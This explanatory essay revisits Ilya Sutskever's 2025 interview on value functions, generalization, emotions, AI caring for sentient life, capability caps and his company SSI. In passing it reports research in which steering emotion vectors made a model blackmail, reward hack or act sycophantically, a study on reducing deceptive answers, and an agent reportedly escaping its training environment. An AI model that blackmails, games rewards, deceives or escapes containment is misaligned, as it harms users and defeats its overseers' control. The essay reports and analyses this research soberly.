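Sutskever said, "This sounds like such lack of faith in deep learning." He accepted that it might be difficult, but fully expected people to use value functions in the future, "if not already". Researchers at ByteDance had already published VAPO, a training method with a learned value model, in April 2025. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. That was more than ten points above the result DeepSeek had reported for its own method with a Qwen model of the same size. The ByteDance researchers had to correct several faults in how value models handle long attempts, so DeepSeek was right about the difficulty. They also changed other parts of the training, so the value model doesn't account for all of the improvement.

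The extra speed could matter a great deal. Sutskever had read on Twitter that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, and he pointed out that each long attempt yields relatively little learning. The Forum post calls Twitter a sketchy source, but notes that if this is true, companies could no longer increase reinforcement learning tenfold without increasing the whole training budget by roughly as much. A method that learned the same thing from a tenth of the attempts would then be worth billions of dollars.

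Sutskever worried more about generalization, though, and faster training doesn't obviously improve it. A perfect value function for programming contests would turn a model into the 10,000-hour student sooner, but the model would still have that student's trouble generalizing beyond contests.

### Could a model pick up emotions from text?

Sutskever left open whether pre-training could supply what the patient he described had lost. Text contains a lot about how people feel and what they do as a result, so a model that learned to predict it well enough might acquire something that serves the same function.

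Some recent evidence favours this possibility. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a review of research on pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, describes a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. They assembled short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and recorded the model's internal activity as it read them. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activity for the other emotions' stories, which left a pattern they call an emotion vector. The main dimension along which these vectors differed had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

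The vectors also affect what the model does, so they are more than a record of which emotion words have just appeared. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, the model used blackmail and reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) more often. Strengthening the "loving" vector made it more sycophantic.

The model uses the same patterns for its own replies, for the user and for characters in stories. Williams notes that developers don't usually train models to be emotionally expressive. Both facts suggest that the model learned the patterns from writing about people, but they also make the patterns look less like a value function, which should concern only the learner's own task. A pattern that responds as readily to a fictional character's despair as to failing code would be a poor guide to whether the code will work, unless the model can distinguish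 between the two. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts, not that it feels emotions as people do, though they add that this difference may not matter for understanding its behaviour.

Ren and colleagues asked models more directly. They showed models transcripts of conversations, presented as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which of two had made it happier. They also asked for ratings of single conversations from 1 to 7. The two measures agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models. Han and colleagues ran an experiment more closely related to reward and value. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model on a maze it could explore only through text, where gold added points, mould subtracted them and each ordinary step subtracted a small amount. They reported finding a "functional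 welfare axis" inside the model.

Williams accepts that these studies have found internal states that influence behaviour, but argues that they don't adequately separate pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences, judgements of value, beliefs about someone else's feelings, or role-play. This is a serious objection if the question is whether a model feels bad. It matters less for Sutskever's claim, because a judgement that things are going badly would work as a value function even if the model felt nothing. To show that pre-training had supplied a value function, researchers would need to find that such a state tracks the model's own chances of success, including on new kinds of task.

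### The "age of research", a year later

Sutskever connected the generalization gap to the recent history of AI research. From roughly 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many ideas. From 2020 to 2025, they mostly scaled up one recipe, pre-training, with more data and computing power, because companies could be confident of a return. He doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything, and concluded that it was time for an "age of research" again, this time with bigger computers. He said the companies' approach "will go some distance and then peter out". He expected it to keep improving without producing the kind of learner he has in mind.

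Many readers took this to mean that scaling was finished. Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* begins its summary of his view by saying that the age of scaling is over. By 28 November 2025, three days after the interview, Sutskever had clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) calls this walking back his comments, while the Forum post says the point had come across in the interview. The interview partly supports both readings. Sutskever told Patel that improvement would continue, but when Patel asked what it would look like if the current approach "stalls out", he described it without objecting to the term.

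When asked how long it would take to get a system that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result, Sutskever said 5 to 20 years, which means between late 2030 and late 2045.

Current methods have not petered out so far. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a high-school mathematics competition. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By autumn 2026, AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each. Mathematics is one of the two fields where Sutskever thought the superiority of human learning was clearest.

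Patel changed his mind as a result. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

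This is awkward for Sutskever, but less than it first appears, because a proof shows what a system can do once trained, not how much training it needed. Sutskever's complaint was about how much training models need, known as sample efficiency, and how well their learning carries over. Patel had made the same distinction in the interview when he asked whether models that beat the average person at mathematics were also better at learning it. Sutskever was sure that people were still better learners. One danger for Sutskever is that "something important" is so vague that no achievement could refute it, so he needs to specify a test that his claim could fail.

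Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests one test, which is how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. He thinks people are still much quicker at this, though that is his impression rather than a measurement. He also says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". So although he now expects superintelligence by 2030, he believes the gap Sutskever described remains.

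Patel also reports a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared training texts and network designs published from 2019 to 2026 to see which accounted for more of the progress in pre-training. Better text accounted for more, mainly because people had found better ways to filter it and to generate new text artificially. Better text can let a model learn more from each page, as a better textbook does for a student, without making the model a better learner. The finding is what one would expect if models' ability to learn had improved less than their results suggest, although the study may have missed new ways of learning that didn't involve a new network design.

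Patel and Sutskever may disagree mostly about how long the missing idea will take to find. Patel thinks AI research suits current models because they are persistent, they can connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and experiments quickly show whether a new training method works. He cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the speedup. If models can do much of the research, the "age of research" might be short. Mowshowitz had similarly objected in 2025 that people who say AI needs another breakthrough tend to talk as if there won't be one.

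Others still expect a wait that fits Sutskever's range. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it above 50%. Yet Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online game shop. Winning alone wouldn't show whether AI can learn from as little experience as people do. One would also have to compare how many hours of play the AI and a teenager each needed with a game they had never seen.

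## Social feelings and an AI that cares about sentient life

Something has to determine what a system tries to achieve, however fast it learns. Sutskever told Patel that evolution has given people some surprisingly abstract aims, and that he finds it mysterious how it did so. The desire for food that smells good is easy to explain, because smell starts with a chemical and genes only have to produce a brain that connects smell sensors to dopamine neurons, which play a part in reward. But people also care about being in good standing with others, which no sensor detects. The brain has to infer it from cues such as a tone of voice or a missing invitation, and what a person has learned partly determines which neurons represent it.

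Sutskever feels strongly that this concern is inborn. The alternative is that children learn it, because adults who are pleased with them provide food and comfort. Approval would then be part of the value function, as a sign of rewards to come. A 2006 experiment by Ilja van Beest and Kipling Williams is some evidence against this. People played a computer ball-tossing game in which they lost money whenever someone threw them the ball, and they still felt worse when the other players left them out. But they could have felt this way because they had learned over a lifetime to expect good things from being included.

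Sutskever also said that even people with all kinds of emotional problems tend to care what others think of them. This claim is weaker, because Damasio found that shame and embarrassment were especially impaired in patients like Elliot. Sutskever thinks the social desires evolved quickly and fairly recently, which makes the puzzle harder, but some of them may be old. In 2005, Robert Deaner and colleagues found that male macaques would give up juice to look at pictures of high-ranking males, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones. Monkeys and people last shared an ancestor more than 25 million years ago.

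### A fixed place in the brain?

Sutskever offered Patel one guess at the mechanism, which he thought was probably false. Neurons in the cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, so neurons that do the same job are close together, and most regions are in about the same place in everyone. Evolution might therefore have wired reward to a location, so that people care about whatever the neurons there compute. Patel objected that in people born blind, another sense takes over the visual area, and he would be surprised if they didn't want others to like them. Sutskever thought an even stronger counterexample was that some children who lose half their brain to surgery still have all their brain regions, which somehow move to the other half.

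Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six such people as adults in 2019 and found the usual functional networks in the remaining hemisphere. But this isn't as damaging to the guess as Sutskever thinks. Most regions have a counterpart in the other hemisphere, so the surviving one doesn't have to move. Language is the main exception. If evolution had marked a spot in each hemisphere, a child who lost one hemisphere would still have the other spot. The evidence from blindness is mixed too. In 2020, Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues had people who were born blind feel 3D-printed faces, and roughly the same region responded as when sighted people see faces. A fixed location still wouldn't be enough, because something also has to ensure that the neurons there compute social standing.

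### Crude detectors and learned predictions

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's theory doesn't need a fixed place in the cortex. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a part that learns almost from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a "steering" part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genome specifies in detail. The steering part has its own crude senses. For example, one of its circuits might respond to small dark things that scuttle and make a child flinch. Other circuits then learn to predict the flinch from the activity in her cortex. Soon the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to make her shudder. Her genes didn't have to specify where her cortex would store the idea of a spider, because the predictor found it by trial and error.

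Byrnes thinks social desires work similarly. Inborn detectors for faces and voices train a predictor that becomes active whenever the child thinks about a person. Other predictors track how that person seems to feel. The steering circuits can then respond to a combination of these signals, although the circuits themselves can't process the meaning of a conversation. In posts from November 2025, he distinguishes a "sympathy reward", for believing that someone you like is happy, from an "approval reward", for believing that they feel good about you.

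A month after the Sutskever interview, Patel discussed how genes could specify such desires with the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who based much of his answer on Byrnes's theory. Marblestone pointed to maps of the brain's cell types, which show far more variety in the steering regions than in the cortex, as one would expect if evolution did its detailed wiring in the steering regions. There is also good evidence for at least one of the crude detectors. Mark Johnson and colleagues reported in 1991 that babies less than an hour old turned further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. Sutskever's counterexample doesn't contradict this theory, because surgeons who remove half of a child's cortex leave the hypothalamus and brainstem in place. The least tested part of the theory is the last step, in which a simple circuit has to distinguish "she is pleased with me" from "she is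 pleased about something else".

If Byrnes is right, what Sutskever calls emotion is partly reward, in the inborn reactions, and partly value, in the learned predictors.

### Would an AI care about us because it resembles us?

Sutskever told Patel that companies had been fixated on building an AI that improves itself, and that there was something better to build, an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". Sentient here means able to feel. He thinks this may be easier than building an AI that cares about humans alone, and his argument has three premises:

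- The AI will itself be sentient.
- Minds model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves, because that is the most efficient way to do it.
- Caring about others emerges from this sharing, as mirror neurons and human empathy for animals suggest.

Sutskever stated the AI's sentience as a fact, but nobody knows whether it's true. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the main scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the theories' conditions. The studies of emotion in language models that Williams reviewed don't settle the question either.

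Mirror neurons are weak evidence for the claim that shared circuits lead to caring. Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma discovered them in macaques in the early 1990s. The cells fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. In 2010, Roy Mukamel and colleagues reported that some of the 1,177 cells they had recorded in the brains of 21 patients behaved similarly. Most of this research concerns actions rather than feelings. The match between seeing and doing may also be learned. In 2007, Caroline Catmur and colleagues trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Afterwards, seeing an index finger move activated their little-finger muscles more.

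Studies of pain fit Sutskever's idea better. In 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women while either they or their partners received painful shocks. Two regions associated with the unpleasantness of pain, the anterior insula and anterior cingulate, responded in both cases. Markus Rütgen and colleagues found in 2015 that a placebo painkiller reduced both people's own pain and their empathy for someone else's. But in 2016, Anjali Krishnan and colleagues looked at finer patterns of brain activity and found that the pattern that tracked people's own pain did not respond to pictures of injuries. So feeling pain and empathizing with someone else's pain seem to involve some of the same brain processes, but not all of them.

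The step from sharing to caring is the weakest. A good model of someone's suffering is also useful to a person who wants to hurt them. In another experiment by Singer's group, published in 2006, men's brains responded less to the pain of someone who had cheated in a game, and reward areas became active. Harma Meffert and colleagues found in 2013 that psychopathic offenders responded weakly to films of people being hurt, but much more normally when told to empathise, so they could apparently use the shared circuits when they wanted to.

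In 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio tried the idea on language models, training them so that their internal activity was more alike when they processed statements about themselves and about others. In a test story, a burglar asks the model where the valuable object is. After the training, a small Mistral model's deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2%. This suggests that overlap between self and other can change behaviour, but the researchers had to add it deliberately, so efficiency alone hadn't produced enough of it. Telling the burglar the truth also isn't an obvious sign that the model cares about the victim.

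Sutskever conceded that human empathy for animals may not be big enough. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of which almost certainly feel pain. If one sentient species cares this little about weaker ones, humans shouldn't want to depend on an AI caring about them in the same way. It's also doubtful that care for all sentient life is easier to teach than care for humans. Language models learn from text in which people mostly worry about people, so with current methods, concern for humans might come more easily than concern for other animals.

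### What if most sentient beings are AIs?

Patel pointed out that there could eventually be trillions or quadrillions of sentient AIs, which makes caring for sentient life an odd criterion if the goal is some kind of human control. With 8 billion people and 8 trillion AIs, humans would be 0.1% of the population the system cared about. This objection assumes that AIs are sentient, which is the same premise that was supposed to make the proposal easy. If they aren't sentient, humans and animals don't have to compete with them for the system's care, but the system has no feelings of its own from which to extend sympathy.

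Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best, but he said it had merit and that it would help to have a short list of ideas for companies to use when the time comes. In his comments on the interview, Mowshowitz saw no grounds for thinking that people would keep control, or survive for long, among AIs that gave them no special weight.

Sutskever also told Patel that a sufficiently powerful system might pursue even a sensible goal, such as caring for sentient life, so single-mindedly that "we might not like the results". For example, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. A human body uses about 100 watts. If an equally happy AI needed only 10, a system that maximised total well-being would support ten AIs rather than one person. Sutskever suggested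 that the answer might be to avoid building a reinforcement learning agent in the usual sense. He mentioned government, whose designers set three parts against one another in a never-ending fight.

Sutskever thinks things could go well for quite some time if the first several very powerful systems care about sentient life or love humanity. He is less sure about what happens after that. Everyone might have an AI that earns money and lobbies for them, then sends a short report. The owner would say "keep it up" and no longer take part in anything. Sutskever's solution, which he said he doesn't like, is for people to become part AI through an advanced brain implant, so that they understand whatever their AI understands. Mowshowitz credited him with admitting that he had no great answer, but thought the implants would solve none of the problems, because people who left more decisions to AI would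 still outcompete those who didn't.

### Capping the most powerful systems

Sutskever also replied to Patel that it would be "materially helpful" to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, but he didn't know how to do it. Mowshowitz didn't know either, and doubted that the idea was coherent.

Sutskever had supported something similar while at OpenAI. In 2023, he, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and suggested that the world might agree to limit how fast their abilities grow each year. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more specific proposal that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would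 have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and who would check.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. This measure would suit current models better than the kind Sutskever wants to build. A system that knows little but learns extremely fast could score badly on its first day and so stay within the capability limit, so someone would have to keep testing it as it learned.

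The proposal fits Sutskever's prediction to Patel that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety once AI began to feel powerful, and that fierce competitors would start to cooperate. Mowshowitz replied that this didn't match what had happened so far. A year later Sutskever looks closer to right, at least about the paranoia. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

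### Are emotions a case of successful alignment?

Patel wondered whether the hold that emotions still have on people is an example of alignment success. In his example, the brainstem has a directive to mate with someone successful but can't understand what success is. The cortex works out what success means in the modern world, and the person pursues that. If a simple mechanism can direct a much more intelligent one, perhaps people could direct a superintelligence.

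Mowshowitz called the record highly mixed. Emotions have adapted flexibly to new circumstances and have often served inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes people and their relatives pass on. But emotions plainly fail people in other ways. He concluded that we're doomed if superintelligent AIs are only about as aligned as we are in this sense.

Contraception shows why, since people kept the desire for sex that evolution gave them but found a way to satisfy it without having children. South Korean women now have fewer than one child each on average. To someone trying to direct an AI, this is a case of desires that survived but often stopped serving their purpose. Patel's example shows that a crude signal can keep an intelligent system interested in something like success, but not that the system will keep producing the result its designer wanted once it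 has better options.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever's attempt at this is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, SSI describes itself as the first "straight-shot" lab, whose only goal and product is a safe superintelligence. It plans to increase its AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to keep this work free from short-term commercial pressure.

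By November 2025, Sutskever was less committed to this plan. When Patel asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he said "Maybe." He still liked avoiding the rat race, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But the work might take a long time, and he had come to think that people have to see powerful AI to understand it, and that reading an essay about it can't have the same effect. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that even if SSI went straight to superintelligence, it would release the system gradually. Mowshowitz objected that by the time everyone can see how powerful AI is, people may have lost most of their ability to steer it.

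SSI would release a system that still had much to learn. Sutskever compared it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who is eager but doesn't know much, and who goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. Gradual release would therefore be part of the system's training as well as a precaution. Safety would also be harder to establish in advance, because a test on the day of release wouldn't show how the system would behave after learning more. Patel noted that copies of the system could learn every job at once and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do, so the combined system might become superintelligent without further research. Sutskever expected rapid economic growth and many companies with specialised AIs. He granted that Patel's argument against specialisation was valid, but had a strong intuition that things wouldn't turn out that way.

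Sutskever told Patel that SSI differs from its rivals mainly in its technical approach, which concerns generalization. He suspects that poor generalization is also part of why alignment is difficult, since a system's grasp of human values, and its pursuit of them, may fail in unfamiliar situations. Better generalization would help with both if the system already had the right aims, but it would also make a system with the wrong aims more capable. Sutskever called the question of what much better generalization would do "still unanswerable". Mowshowitz found Sutskever's picture of alignment shallow but thought it got much of the overall strategy right.

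SSI is so secretive that outsiders cannot judge whether safety is in fact ahead. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* remarks that little is known about the company beyond the money it has raised. SSI's *Updates* (2025) records that it raised $1 billion in September 2024 and that Gross, then chief executive, left in June 2025, after which Sutskever took over. Sutskever told Patel that he had refused Meta's offer to buy the company, while Gross "in some sense said yes" and went to Meta. By the time of the interview, SSI had raised $3 billion. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that other companies divide their computing power among many projects, and that SSI had enough to show whether its ideas were correct.

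On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial" investment in SSI, which had given it rare access to its research. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI as saying it would have ten times as much computing power within 12 months and that its research was now "worth scaling". Neither company disclosed the sum. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of several billion dollars and puts SSI's total funding above $7 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) says Nvidia put in about $5 billion of a $7 billion total, which doesn't quite fit with the $3 billion SSI had already raised. Nvidia's interest is some evidence that SSI has found something, but Nvidia makes the chips SSI will use, so it isn't a neutral judge.

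According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in early August that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gained access to the most important new model of the year, but didn't name it. Andrew Curran, who follows AI news, passed on an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after release. Baker's and Casado's firms have both invested in SSI.

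The next day, Globes reported Baker's claim that the launch would come by early the following week. It also cited unnamed experts who described a model that updates its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while reading a document. That would match the learner Sutskever described to Patel, but SSI has confirmed none of it. That August, FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, gave an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that it would make nothing public by the end of 2028. As of 5 December 2026, there is no sign that SSI has released a model, a product or a research paper.
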